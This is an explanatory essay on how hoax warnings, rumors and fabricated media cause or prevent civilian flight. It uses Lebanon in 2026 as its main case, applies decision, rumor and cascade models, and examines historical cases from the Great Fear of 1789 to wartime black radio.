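# False reports and fabricated media as causes of flight in conflict zones

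## What it means for a false report to make people flee

People in war zones decide whether to leave home partly based on what they hear, some of which is false. Forged orders, hoax calls, doctored pictures and ordinary rumors have all led people to flee, and historians have described such episodes as far back as rural France in 1789. It is much harder to tell how often the false report caused the flight, or whether AI tools that produce convincing voices, text and images have made such episodes more common.

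Two events in Lebanon in March 2026 show the problem on a small scale. Around 4 a.m. on 18 March, during a war between Israel and the armed group Hezbollah, the Israeli military posted a map marking a building in Beirut's Bachoura district. An air strike levelled the building about an hour later, according to The Pulse of NH's *Israel destroys building in Beirut* (2026). Nobody was inside by then. The National (2026) reported that one resident had left in the night with his wife and three children, taking only the clothes they had on. On 10 March, in the coastal town of Jounieh, the municipality had cleared a hotel and nearby buildings after a worker received a phone message threatening a strike, according to L'Orient Today's *Series of false alarms for Israeli strikes in Jounieh*. No strike came, and the municipality called the message a false alarm meant to spread panic.

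### The terms

A rumor is a report that circulates without confirmation from a source able to confirm it, and it may turn out to be true. In Zouk Mosbeh, a few miles from Jounieh, residents grew anxious that same week over talk that a building had to be emptied, though the municipal chief told L'Orient Today that nobody had received any call. An evacuation warning is a message from an armed force or authority telling civilians to leave a place. A hoax warning deliberately imitates an evacuation warning but does not come from the body it names. The Jounieh message was a hoax warning, according to the municipality. Because the definition depends on who sent the message, a message can be a hoax warning whether or not a strike follows.

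Fabricated media are text, sound, images or video that someone has made or altered to deceive. The term also covers genuine material passed off as something else, such as footage of an old air strike reposted as if it were new. Generative media are the subset that an AI model produces.

Disinformation is false material spread by someone who knows that it is false. Because the term depends on the sender's state of mind, a forged warning is disinformation when its author sends it, but not when a frightened aunt who believes it forwards it to protect her family. Proof that somebody meant to cause a panic therefore does not show that anybody panicked, and a rumor that nobody invented on purpose can still make a whole street flee.

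Flight means physically leaving home or shelter to escape a feared danger, whether for hours or for years. This includes both the guests of a hotel that soon reopened and a family that never goes back. Some flight is anticipatory displacement, in which people leave before any attack because they expect one. In *Displaced Before the Strike*, Hucen Sleiman (2026), an architect and researcher in Paris, describes a case from an earlier round of the same conflict. One night in early October 2024, WhatsApp users in the southern suburbs of Beirut began sharing a satellite picture of the Haret Hreik district with a red circle drawn on it. Families compared maps and argued over whether their building was inside the circle, and by morning, Sleiman writes, the buildings were empty.

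The last two terms are legal. The United Nations' Guiding Principles of 1998 define an internally displaced person as someone who has had to leave home, chiefly because of armed conflict, widespread violence, human rights abuses or disasters, or "in order to avoid" their effects, and who has not crossed an international border. The phrase "in order to avoid" covers people who leave ahead of the harm, and the definition does not require that the harm then arrive. On a natural reading, then, a person who flees a war because of a false report can be an internally displaced person.

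Someone who crossed a border because of a false report, and who has nothing else to fear at home, would have a weak claim to refugee status under the 1951 Refugee Convention or the regional agreements in Africa and Latin America. The Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country with a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The regional agreements also cover people escaping war and serious disorder.

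### Two routes to flight, and a reason to stay

A false report can displace people directly, when they flee the danger it describes, as happened in Jounieh. The people who move received the report themselves, or officials acting on it told them to go, so an investigator can ask them what they heard.

On the indirect route, a false report sets off violence and people flee the violence. For example, a town hears a false rumor that members of a minority have murdered a child, a crowd burns the minority's houses, and the owners run. The owners may never have heard the rumor, so a survey that asked why they left would record arson and miss the rumor. To establish the indirect route, an investigator has to prove that the report caused the violence and that the violence caused the flight. The second link is rarely in doubt, but the first usually is, because places where a crowd will burn houses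 over a rumor tend to have other reasons for violence as well.

A false report can also keep people where they are, or bring them back, when they would have been safer elsewhere. Clear cases of this are scarce. *Israel told people to evacuate Beirut's southern suburbs* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that on 8 April 2026 an Israeli military official posted an urgent alert to residents of the southern suburbs, and that strikes then hit the centre of the city, where many people from the bombarded areas had taken refuge. AP (2026) reported more than 350 deaths across Lebanon that day. The alert comes close to false reassurance, but it included no assurance that the centre was safe. It could have kept people there only if they took a warning about one district to mean that another was safe, and those who had already found shelter in the centre had other reasons to stay.

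AP's account of Mohammad Shahadat, who fled the southern town of Shaqra at the start of the war, comes closer to a case of a false report making someone flee. A week into a ceasefire, neighbors told him the situation there was calm, and he went home. Days later, after another Israeli warning, he was back in a tent in Beirut. But the neighbors may have been right on the day they spoke.

Earlier false reports can also keep people from fleeing by making them doubt true ones. Ali al-Salim, from the southern village of Siddiqin, received a call from a man who said he was an Israeli officer and told him to leave. Al-Salim thought the caller was a prankster or a thief who wanted the house empty, because that had happened to his family in a previous war. The call was apparently genuine, and a missile later hit the house. Researchers call it the false-alarm effect when people stop responding to true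 warnings after many false ones.

The harm from false reports that persuade people to stay is probably under-recorded. Journalists and relief workers meet those who leave, in traffic jams and shelters, but people who stayed and died cannot tell anyone what they had heard.

### What "cause" requires

A false report caused a household to flee if, without the report, the household would have stayed or left later. Let T₁ be the time the household leaves if the report reaches it, and T₀ the time it would have left without the report, where never leaving counts as the latest possible time. The report caused flight if T₁ is earlier than T₀, and caused the household to stay longer if T₁ is later than T₀. If the two are equal, the report made no difference, even if the household was talking about it when it left.

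When a household would have left without the false report is always a guess, and the quality of the evidence depends on how good that guess is. For the Jounieh hotel the guess is very good, because guests do not normally all leave a hotel on a Tuesday, the order to leave came straight after the message, and business resumed once officials had dismissed the message. For a family in a southern village under bombardment the guess is poor, since they might well have left that evening anyway. In that case the false report may have changed only the hour of departure, though an hour can decide whether people travel in daylight with medicines and an elderly parent, or at 3 a.m. without them.

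A false report can make people flee without being the only cause. A hoax warning in Lebanon is persuasive because residents have received genuine ones. L'Orient Today noted in its report on Jounieh that the Israeli army had repeatedly contacted residents during the war to order them out of buildings that it then struck. Without that record, the same message would probably have made few people leave. It is reasonable to call the hoax a cause of the evacuation, as long as the real strikes are counted as a cause too.

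A false report can also make people flee without being believed. On 4 March 2026, when threatening calls spread across Lebanon, a judge ordered the courthouse in Baabda emptied although a source close to the municipality described the threat as neither serious nor confirmed, according to L'Orient Today's *Threatening calls and preventive evacuations across Lebanon* (2026). The Economy Ministry evacuated its own building until somebody could verify a call about a neighboring one. Officials may think a message is probably fake and still act on it, because an unnecessary evacuation wastes a morning's work, while a wrong decision to stay may get people killed. Formal models of the decision to leave define this trade-off precisely. A study that measures only whether people believe a false report can therefore underestimate how many will move because of it. It can also overestimate movement, since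 threats don't always lead to evacuation. In Adonis, near Jounieh, a resident received a threatening call and no evacuation followed.

### Why war makes the answer hard to find

In a bombarded city, true warnings, false warnings and unannounced attacks can all come in the same night. *Fear in central Beirut as Israel strikes, with and without warning* (Golden, 2026) describes a family who ran in their pyjamas from a school near the Bachoura building when a genuine warning came. Other strikes in the city that night and morning came without warning and killed at least 12 people. A resident of central Beirut who left the next day might have been responding to the warning, the unannounced strikes, a false message on a neighbor's phone, or three weeks without sleep. Most people could not tell an interviewer how much each of these contributed to their decision, and the interviewer could not work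 it out for them.

It is also difficult to establish which reports were false. Whether a strike followed is an unreliable test, because a genuine warning may be followed by a delayed strike or none at all. AP reported that Israel warned in the spring of 2026 that it would attack the main border crossing between Lebanon and Syria. The crossing closed for several days, but the strike never came. The warning was genuine in the sense that it came from its stated source. In Haret Hreik, the strike came two days after the map, so anyone who classified the warning after 36 hours would have wrongly recorded it as a false alarm.

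Official verdicts sometimes rest on little evidence as well. The morning after the Jounieh incident, a threatening call emptied an apartment building and a college in Hazmieh, southeast of Beirut. L'Orient Today's *A building and Élysée College in Hazmieh evacuated following a suspicious call* (2026) reports that army intelligence judged the call a hoax, but its only source for this is a nearby resident. The security source who dismissed the calls of 4 March as hoaxes was relying on the experience of 2024, and told the newspaper that checks were still under way. The same source thought that most such calls were either bad jokes or psychological warfare by the Israeli army. If the Israeli army did place some of them without planning a strike, they were not hoax warnings by the definition above, because the sender would be the body it claimed to be and the deception would be in the threat.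 Roland Abi Najem, a Lebanese cybersecurity expert, told AP that "there is no way to know if a call is real or fake". That is about right for a family with ten minutes to act, though too strong for an investigator with months and access to phone records.

Al-Salim's story shows all of these difficulties. He received a true warning, doubted it because of an earlier deception, stayed, and left with his wife and sons when air strikes came closer. One could attribute his departure to the strikes alone, or to the strikes together with the warning call he had half-dismissed. Anyone compiling a table of causes has to decide between the two.

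### What displacement figures leave out

Official displacement statistics mostly cannot fill the gap. The standard global source, the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), reports both how many people are living in displacement on a given date and how many movements occurred over a period. A family of four that flees three times adds twelve movements. IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) gives 32.3 million movements from conflict and violence during 2025, the highest figure on record.

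IDMC's *About our data* sets no minimum for the distance people travel, the time they stay away or the number who go, so short moves can count. Whether a move enters the database depends on the available data. Where an authority tallies evacuees, even a move of a few hours is included. The total for disasters in 2025 includes nearly 1.6 million pre-emptive evacuations after tsunami alerts in Chile and Japan, although no large-scale destruction followed in either country. Those people left home because of an alert and could soon return, much like the hotel guests in Jounieh, who were not counted.

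In wars there is often nobody to count the displaced. IDMC found that nearly three-quarters of the countries and territories with people displaced by conflict had no up-to-date figures at the end of 2025. It treats governments, UN agencies and local authorities as its most reliable sources, uses press reports mainly as a cross-check, and does not publish figures it cannot verify. This is sensible for a global database, but it makes hoax evacuations less likely to be counted, because they tend to produce a newspaper story and no headcount. L'Orient Today, for example, reported that the Jounieh cordon had a radius of about 500 metres but gave no number of people.

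Relief agencies' counts also tend to miss people who move only a short distance, because they mostly cover those who enter a collective shelter, cross a district boundary or register for aid. Sleiman found that many families in Beirut's southern suburbs responded to a warning by going down to the basement or to a neighbor's ground-floor flat, and that some villagers in the south moved a few hundred metres, to just outside the marked area. They went home and then left again, some within days. Less than 100 hours into the fighting of March 2026, the Norwegian Refugee Council put the number of displaced people in Lebanon above 300,000, while the health ministry's emergency centre counted a little over 110,000 in collective shelters, according to Amnesty International's *Israel's mass evacuation orders in Lebanon sow panic and fuel humanitarian suffering*. If both figures are right, more than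 half of the displaced were outside collective shelters, and the larger figure probably still leaves out the families in basements.

In a companion essay on refugee law, Sleiman (2026) argues that the formal definition of internal displacement may exclude a family that repeatedly leaves home but stays within its district. The Guiding Principles do not support this, since the only boundary they mention is the international one. But the practical complaint is still valid, because families whom nobody records may get no help even if they meet the definition.

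IDMC sorts movements by trigger, chiefly "conflict and violence" or "disaster", so a person who fled a hoax in a war zone would be counted under conflict, along with people who fled bombs. Its tables therefore can't show what share of flight false reports cause, and better counting would not change that. The cases where the cause is clearest, short evacuations of single buildings, are also the most likely to be missing from the tables.

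### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Each research method either offers a substitute for the missing T₀ or does without one. Theories of how people make decisions based on uncertain news predict which reports should make them flee, and when a sensible person would flee because of a message that is probably false. Archives of forged broadcasts, leaflets and whispering campaigns show what the senders wanted and sometimes what they believed they had achieved. Natural experiments, which use an accident such as hills blocking a radio signal in place of random assignment, come closest to T₀. Researchers compare places that a broadcast reached with similar places that it did not. Interviews and surveys record what people heard and the reasons they give for leaving.

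Case reports of hoax messages can show that a false report emptied a building and how quickly, but not how often similar hoaxes fail. Case reports of false accusations can show how a rumor led indirectly to the burning of a street. Measurements of movement after true and false alarms can show how many people leave, how fast, and whether they respond less after each false alarm.

Experiments on generative media test whether people can tell synthetic material from real and whether it changes what they believe. Field reports from recent wars examine whether it has made anyone flee. Other studies test whether people in a hurry notice and trust a mark showing that a warning is authenticated or that a file has provenance, a verifiable record of where it came from and how it was changed. Trials of platform limits, internet shutdowns and local rumor checking test whether slowing false reports also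 slows true warnings.

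## Theory: how people decide to leave on uncertain news

### Danger at home and danger on the road

Justin Schon argues in *Time to Go* that civilians compare the danger they perceive at home with the danger they perceive on the way out. The paper draws on interviews with 179 Syrian refugees in Turkey in 2016. Schon calls this comparison a security calculation, and it has three outcomes. Some families stay because they don't think home is dangerous enough to leave, which Schon labels "no migration". Others want to leave but think the road is too dangerous, a state known as involuntary immobility. Families migrate when home seems dangerous enough and the road seems safe enough.

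Families often pass through all three states in that order. Schon separates "never-movers", who will refuse to leave however bad things get, from "delayed-movers", who are waiting for a safer road, a car or money. An outsider who sees that a house is still occupied cannot tell which kind of family lives there.

A false report can change how dangerous people think it is to stay or to travel. A hoax warning makes home seem more dangerous. A false report that a road has opened makes travel seem safer, and could lead delayed-movers who decided to leave months ago to set out. A false report of killings at a checkpoint could keep the same people from leaving. One of Schon's interviewees, who travelled from Damascus to Beirut, had heard a rumor that doctors and engineers could get through checkpoints by showing their professional cards. The family did not believe this would work, but the interviewee's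 father, an engineer, tried it at the first checkpoint and it did.

The evidence for the security calculation is mixed. In Schon's own test, an index of obstacles on the route did not predict when people left, but believing they had useful connections did. Single events may also matter less than the theory suggests. Good Authority's *What new evidence from Somalia tells us* reports that the timing of displacement there depended mainly on the war's geographic scope and the balance of power, and less on individual events. If that is true elsewhere, a false report will more often change the day a family leaves than whether it leaves. Holland and Peters (2020) describe a similar pattern among Syrians and Iraqis who went to Europe. Violence and poverty led them to learn about migrating, and a political change in a receiving country could then prompt them to move.

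### How a family should treat a warning that may be a hoax

Schon's account leaves open how much a family should revise its estimate of the danger when a doubtful message arrives, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a way to calculate it. The following example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that on any given day the chance of an attack on a family's street is 2%. When an attack is coming, a warning arrives 80% of the time. On quiet days a warning arrives 4% of the time, and all of these are hoaxes that the family cannot tell from the real thing. In 1,000 days there will be about 20 attacks, 16 of them with a warning, and 980 quiet days, 39 of them with a hoax. The family therefore receives 55 warnings, of which 16 are true:

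P(attack | warning) = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.04) ≈ 29%

Suppose that staying at home during an attack would do the family 100 units of harm, and that leaving would do it 10 units whether or not an attack came. The expected harm from staying is 100 times the probability of attack, so the family should leave whenever that probability is above 10%. Without a warning it stays, because 2% is below 10%. With a warning it leaves, even though the warning is more likely to be false than true. Officials in Lebanon who emptied buildings over calls they doubted may have reasoned this way, and a rare hoax makes careful people leave for the same reason.

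Hoaxes stop causing flight when they become common. If hoaxes arrive on 20% of quiet days, the family receives 212 warnings in 1,000 days, and still only 16 are true. A warning now raises the chance of attack to about 7.5%, which is below the 10% break-even point for leaving, so the family stays. It also stays on the 16 days when the warning is true, because it cannot tell true warnings from hoaxes. This is the logic of the false-alarm effect, and it does not depend on the family being careless or tired. A warning means exactly a 10% chance of attack when hoaxes arrive on about 15% of quiet days.

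| Share of quiet days with a hoax | True warnings in 1,000 days | Hoaxes in 1,000 days | Chance that a warning is true | Total cost of obeying every warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16 | 39 | 29% | about 950 |
| 15% (break-even) | 16 | 144 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% | about 2,500 |

A family that ignores every warning loses 2,000 in each case, because it is at home for all 20 attacks. At the 4% rate, acting on warnings more than halves those losses. Each additional hoax reduces that benefit, which disappears at the break-even point.

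The break-even point depends on the family's circumstances. If the chance of attack were 5% a day, the family would keep responding until hoaxes came on about 38% of quiet days. If the family could shelter in a basement at a loss of 5, the break-even point would be about 31% at the original chance of attack. If the road were under fire and leaving meant a loss of 30, the family would stay even at the 4% hoax rate, because a 29% chance of losing 100 is slightly better than a certain loss of 30. In Schon's terms, that family is involuntarily immobile. The model therefore predicts that hoaxes will displace the most people where real attacks are frequent, moving involves little loss and earlier hoaxes have been few.

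Real families don't know the hoax rate and have to estimate it from the warnings they remember. They will probably count a genuine warning as false if the strike came days later or never came. An army that issues warnings and then cancels the strikes can therefore weaken the response to its warnings as much as a prankster can.

Families can also check a warning before acting on it. *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (Merlino, Pin and Tabasso) models people who can believe a message, disbelieve it or make an effort to verify it, and concludes that successful policies against rumors increase the incentive to verify. In the example, an instant, always accurate check would be worth about 7 to a family that had just received a warning at the 4% hoax rate, because the family would then leave only if the warning was true. The check would be worth nothing if it took an hour and the strike came in ten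 minutes.

### Rumor as a way of working out what is happening

The family in the example considers the message alone, but in practice people ask each other about such messages. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed in 1947 that the amount of rumor in circulation varies with the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence, so there should be no rumor about something unimportant or already clear. During bombardment, importance and ambiguity are both high. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, notes that the formula identifies the important variables but that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship. Even if the formula is right, it predicts how much people will talk, not how many will leave.

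Allport and Postman also studied how reports change as they spread. In such experiments, one person describes a picture or repeats a message to the next, who passes it on. The reports grew shorter, kept a few selected details and drifted toward what the tellers already assumed. If warnings change in the same way, an order to leave one building could become an order to leave the district. But critics object that laboratory subjects have nothing at stake. Theodore Caplow, who studied informal communication among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, found that many reports became more accurate as they spread, because the men tried to check them and stopped listening to unreliable sources.

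Shibutani saw rumor as group problem-solving. When people want more news than official channels supply, they pool what they know and settle on the most plausible explanation. Censorship and broken communications therefore produce rumors, and a rumor usually survives because it fits what people already believe. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, add that rumors also help people manage threats. Someone who hears that a dam is about to burst can leave town. Other rumors only make a bad event easier to bear, for instance by explaining why it happened. On this view, false reports are most likely to cause flight when they name a danger people can still escape.

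According to Jean-Noël Kapferer, who wrote a book on rumors, a report stops being a rumor once official sources confirm or deny it. Prochaska, Vera and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Misleading Ourselves*, a study of rumors about American elections. They argue that people trying to make sense of events look for a plausible story more than an accurate one, and that disinformation takes advantage of this. The definition depends on an official source whose word would settle the matter. In Beirut, the source best able to confirm an evacuation warning is the army bombing the city, and residents have reasons not to believe its denials.

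According to Shibutani, denials are usually ineffective because a rumor would not have developed unless it was plausible. Convincing people that the enemy has a powerful propaganda machine does seem to work, because they then dismiss any inconvenient report as propaganda. In the worked example, this raises the hoax rate that people assume, and if it rises far enough, they will ignore true warnings too.

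### Neighbors' departure as evidence

Shibutani also observed that a rumor becomes more credible when people see others act on it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed what can happen when each person's choice depends on how many others have already made it. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he also lists migration as an application, and the example applies directly to a street of 100 households.

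Suppose that on a street of 100 households, one will leave even if nobody else does, another will leave once one has gone, another once two have gone, and so on up to 99. Each departure triggers the next, and the whole street empties. If the household with a threshold of one departure instead had a threshold of two, the first household would leave and the other 99 would stay. The two streets are almost identical, but an observer who saw only the results would wrongly conclude that their residents were very different. More formally, if F(x) is the share of households with a threshold of x or less, with thresholds expressed as shares of the street, and r(t) is the share that has left by time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and departures stop where F(r) = r.

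A hoax can close the gap by persuading one household with a threshold of two to leave at once. Two households have then left, so the other household with a threshold of two follows, and the street empties after all. If the message reached nobody else, the other 99 households left without hearing it, and nearly all of them would tell an interviewer that they went because others were going. Granovetter points out that the spread of disease has the same formal structure, and researchers have fitted an epidemic model to the rural panic in France in 1789.

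Granovetter's model applies only if the gains and losses from acting depend on how many others act. This is plausible for flight. As a street empties, the people who stay have less help and face more looting. Travelling with others may also be safer, although a packed road can be more dangerous than an empty one.

Neighbors' departures can also matter simply as information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys models in which people act one after another, each with some private information, and see what earlier people did but not why. Suppose that danger and safety are equally likely, and that Ann has heard something alarming and leaves. Bob sees her go. If his own information is also alarming, he leaves. If it is reassuring, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If he leaves too, Carol knows that Ann had bad news and that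 Bob probably did, so she goes even if her own information is reassuring. Everyone after Carol is in the same position. In this information cascade, the departures after Bob's add no new information, even if a long line of cars looks convincing.

Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. When private information is only slightly better than a guess, a cascade has about a 75% chance of forming after two people. If each person's information is right 60% of the time, late movers in the model do the right thing only about 63% of the time. If people could see one another's information, a long enough line of them would almost certainly learn the truth. A group chat in which people say what they know and how they know it should therefore be a better guide than watching who is loading a car.

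These figures assume that each person's information is independent. If a hoax reaches everyone on the street, Ann, Bob and Carol have three copies of the same false signal, and comparing what they heard does not help unless one of them knows something else. *Rumors and Social Networks* (Bloch, Demange and Kranton, 2018) models people deciding whether to pass a message on, knowing that some senders want a particular outcome whatever the truth. The network can then filter messages, and the biased senders may gain by being few, much as a hoax in the worked example depends on hoaxes being rare.

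Cascade models also predict that a small amount of public information can undo a cascade, because everybody in it knows that it rests on little evidence. This fits the case of the hotel in Jounieh, where business resumed after officials dismissed the threat, but it conflicts with Shibutani's view that denials usually fail. The disagreement may be about who issues the denial, since the models assume that everyone knows how reliable the new information is, while Shibutani was describing people who distrust official sources.

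### When people talk about whether to believe it

*The Power of Whispers* (Chen, Lu and Suen, 2012) models a revolt in which people may discuss a rumor before acting on it. Each citizen has some private information about how strong the regime is, and all of them hear the same rumor, which may be informative or pure noise. They give the rumor more weight the closer it is to what they already know, so they mostly disregard wild rumors. If they cannot talk to each other, a rumor against the regime leads fewer people to revolt than the same news from a trusted source would.

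The citizens then pair up, and each tells the other whether they believe the rumor. Some will revolt and some will stay at home whatever they hear, but a "swing population" decides based on the other person's answer. When a rumor is close to the truth, many people hear that somebody else believes it, and more of them revolt than would have without the conversation. If private information is neither very good nor very poor, talk can even lead more people to revolt over a doubtful rumor than over trusted news, because a skeptic who unexpectedly hears "I believe it" revises their view sharply. When a rumor is far from the truth, most people hear that others doubt it, and talk reduces its effect.

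For flight, this predicts that discussion will help plausible false warnings and weaken implausible ones. The comparison with revolt is loose, because a revolt fails if too few people join, while one family can flee on its own. Two other results seem likely to apply to flight. Chen and colleagues find that a regime that constantly advertises its strength makes rumors of its weakness more credible, because people expect false reports to sound like the propaganda. A government that always insists a city is safe may likewise make alarming reports more believable. They also find that censorship does not necessarily help the regime, because people take the absence of rumors as a bad sign.

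### If people panic

All of these theories assume that people weigh evidence, at least roughly. Shibutani thought they do so when excitement is mild, but that intense excitement relaxes their critical ability and they act on reports they would otherwise question. One week after severe floods in 1955, the people of Port Jervis, New York, fled town on a rumor that a dam was about to break. They may have panicked, but leaving could also have been sensible, since they had just seen a flood and had good reason to think another one likely, and leaving for a few hours is a small inconvenience.

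Panic would contradict the theories in different ways. Panicked people would run onto roads more dangerous than their homes, so Schon's involuntary immobility would disappear. They would respond to the twentieth hoax as they did to the first, so there would be no false-alarm effect. A small correction would not stop a cascade, and wild rumors would cause as many people to flee as plausible ones. Granovetter's model would be affected least. He assumes rational actors, but his calculation needs only a threshold for each household, which fear could set just as well. Panic would lower the thresholds, so more people would flee.

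People can also stay without weighing the danger. Shibutani notes that in disasters many wait until the last possible moment to leave. Prochaska and colleagues cite the organizational theorist Karl Weick's study of the Mann Gulch wildfire, in which firefighters thought the fire less dangerous after learning that colleagues had stopped for dinner. Taking cues from others can therefore lead people to stay when those around them seem calm, as well as to leave when others do.

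It is hard to tell from a single event whether people panicked or weighed the risks, because almost any decision makes sense under some assumption about what they stood to lose. In the worked example, the chance of attack at the 20% hoax rate was only 7.5%. That was too low to justify leaving if a family valued the loss from an attack at 100, but high enough if it valued the loss at 133. Repeated alarms are a better test. If people are weighing the risks, fewer should leave as false alarms accumulate, and those who lose the most by leaving should be the first to stay.

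## Archives: forged broadcasts, leaflets and whispering campaigns, 1789 to 1954

### The Great Fear of 1789

Historians have long disagreed over whether panic or calculation drove the Great Fear, a false alarm just after the fall of the Bastille in 1789. Between 20 July and 6 August, rumors spread through most of rural France that armed brigands were coming and that the aristocracy was plotting to crush the Revolution. The socialist leader Jaurès wrote in *Socialist History of the French Revolution* that peasants all over the country took up arms and searched for brigands who could not be found. Some villagers hid in the woods or ran to the nearest town, but more often the men gathered to fight.

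Nobody has shown that anyone planned the Great Fear of 1789. Georges Lefebvre, whose 1932 book is still the main account, found no plot and explained how the alarm kept itself going. Villagers who saw a distant militia marching to meet the rumored brigands often mistook the militia for the brigands. When no enemy appeared, many of the armed men turned on local landowners and burned the records of what peasants owed. Fewer than 20 people died, according to Popular Science's *Rumors spread like viruses. The French Revolution proved it*, but some noble families left for the towns or for exile. The false rumor caused their flight indirectly, since they were running from men who had armed themselves because of it.

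In *Epidemiology models explain rumour spreading during France's Great Fear of 1789* (*Nature*, 2025), Zapperi, Varlet-Bertrand and colleagues treated the rumor as an infection passing between towns. Lefebvre had collected letters and reports that dated and located each outbreak. The team used these records to map the outbreaks onto the eighteenth-century road network and worked out the most probable path from one town to the next. ZME Science's *The French Revolution spread like a virus and yet was remarkably rational* lists several separate starting points, including Clisson on 20 July, Nogent-le-Bernard on 21 July and Vesoul on 22 July.

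In the model a town is susceptible, infected, recovered or infected again. If s, i and r are the shares of towns that are susceptible, infected and recovered, a common way to write such a model is:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi + ρri

dr/dt = γi − ρri

β measures how readily an infected town alarms a susceptible one, γ how quickly the alarm dies down, and ρ how readily it returns. At the start, when nearly every town is susceptible, each infected town alarms about β/γ others. Epidemiologists call this ratio the basic reproduction number, and the outbreak grows if it is above one. Later the outbreak shrinks because few untouched towns remain, even if nobody has corrected the rumor.

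The alarm peaked on 30 July and then fell quickly. It travelled about 45 km a day, and 40% of the places it reached were near a postal relay, where riders changed horses. The Japanese text of Nature Asia's press release *社会科学:フランス革命期の「大恐怖」における噂の拡散を可視化* (2025) mistranslates the speed as 45 km an hour. The English text and Cerati's newspaper account in *The Great Fear of 1789 as an epidemic* both give 45 km a day. At 45 km an hour, faster than a horse can run for long, the rumor would have crossed France in a day.

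In *Epidémiologie de la Grande Peur*, Parent and Bastidon (2025), two members of the team, think the results settle the old argument between Jon Elster and Lefebvre. Elster, a social theorist, explains the Great Fear by uncontrolled emotion among people ready to believe wild rumors, while Lefebvre saw a political movement with reasons behind it. The rumor was more likely to reach populous, literate and richer towns than remote and ignorant ones. Parent and Bastidon also found that attacks on landowners were concentrated in regions where a lord had to produce documents to prove ownership, so burning the documents ended his claim. Where the peasant had to prove ownership, making the lord sign a renunciation was enough.

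The finding about documents is good evidence that the people who burned them knew the law. It is little help in understanding the people who had taken up arms days earlier against nonexistent brigands. Those people may have been both frightened and well informed about property rights. The finding about literate towns is weaker support for the rational reading, because any news, true or false, would reach large towns on main roads first, and more letters survive from such towns. According to ZME Science, the social and economic data covered only towns of more than 2,000 people, and most peasants lived in smaller places.

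Parent and Bastidon also link the end of the rumor on 6 August to the National Assembly's vote to abolish feudal privileges on the night of 4 August. The dates don't fit well. The decline had begun on 30 July, five days before the vote. News leaving Versailles at 45 km a day would have covered 90 km by 6 August, while the alarm was dying out in the Pyrenees, more than 600 km away. A courier riding three times as fast would have needed most of a week to get there. In the epidemic model, the rumor declined because it was running out of new towns, so the vote isn't needed to explain the decline.

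### German clandestine radio and the French exodus of 1940

In May 1940 German officials tried to cause the kind of alarm in France that had spread by itself in 1789. They used black propaganda, which pretends to come from the side it is aimed at. Several German radio stations posed as French ones, including one that pretended to speak for the French Communists.

The minutes of propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels's daily conferences are direct evidence that Germany meant to cause panic in France. The historian Willi Boelcke published a selection of them in the 1960s. On 17 May 1940, a week after the invasion began, Goebbels told his staff that the secret radio stations should do everything they could to create panic there. The stations were to sound entirely French and pick up rumors that the government was about to leave Paris.

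Over the following weeks between six and ten million people fled south and west, but most had other reasons to go. Belgians and northern French families had been on the roads since 10 May, before Goebbels gave the instruction. Many came from places the German army had occupied in the First World War, and knew people it had shot or deported. German aircraft were bombing towns and roads, and French officials were ordering some districts to evacuate. The government did leave Paris on 10 June, so the rumor Goebbels wanted spread turned out to be true. The news probably led more Parisians to flee than the rumor had.

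Nobody recorded who listened to the stations and when those people left, so historians cannot show that the broadcasts caused flight. Both sides also had reason to exaggerate the stations' effect afterwards, since German propagandists could take credit for a victory and French politicians and generals could blame hidden enemies for a defeat. The stations may have made some families leave hours or days earlier, but they probably don't account for much of the exodus.

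### British broadcasts on German frequencies, 1945

Britain had been preparing something similar with better equipment. FCDO Services' *Aspidistra*, a British government page, dates the project to 16 May 1941, when Winston Churchill heard about a proposed transmitter strong enough to pass for a German one and encouraged its development. The transmitter, also called Aspidistra, stood in Sussex. German stations often went off the air during raids so that bombers could not navigate by their signals. Aspidistra could then take over a station's frequency and insert British announcements into what sounded like the normal German program.

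British operators began these intrusions in late March 1945, as Allied armies advanced from the Rhine. On 30 March they warned listeners that the Allies were telephoning false messages into towns that Germany still held, and on 8 April they warned of forged banknotes. On 9 April they told civilians to move to seven "bomb-free zones" in central and southern Germany, none of which existed. The announcement makes sense only as an attempt to make civilians flee onto the roads, where they would get in the German army's way.

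German radio tried to expose the intrusions by warning listeners that the enemy was broadcasting false instructions on German frequencies. The British operators then broadcast a similar warning. Because anybody with a microphone could read it out, listeners couldn't use the warning to tell which station was real. Modern schemes for authenticating warnings try to attach something that an impostor can't copy.

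The copied disclaimer may also have worked against the bomb-free zones. A family would set out for a zone only if it believed the radio, but the disclaimer and the talk of false telephone calls gave it reasons to doubt every order to move, including genuine German ones. Such confusion could still help an invading army, but it would lead people to stay where they were.

The German disclaimer is good evidence that German officials noticed the intrusions and worried about them, but it does not show what civilians did. A German letter dated 29 March 1945 cannot show how civilians responded to the bomb-free zones either. It was written eleven days before the zones were first announced on the air, so it can be evidence only about the first intrusions. By April 1945 millions of people were already on the move inside Germany, many to escape the Soviet army, and power cuts had silenced many radios.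 Historians have no count of people who set out for a bomb-free zone, if any did.

Most of what is known comes from the British side. Soley's *Radio Warfare* (1989) names three books as the main studies of British and German psychological warfare. Sefton Delmer, who wrote one of them, ran the British black stations, and Ellic Howe, who wrote another, produced forged documents for the same department. Officials apparently destroyed many of the department's papers after the war. A paper on British black radio from NYMAS, a military history society in New York, warns that military historians tend to write as if cheering for one side, and calls the reception of the broadcasts "a crucial issue". Scripts and schedules can show what was broadcast from Sussex, but not who in Germany heard it and fled.

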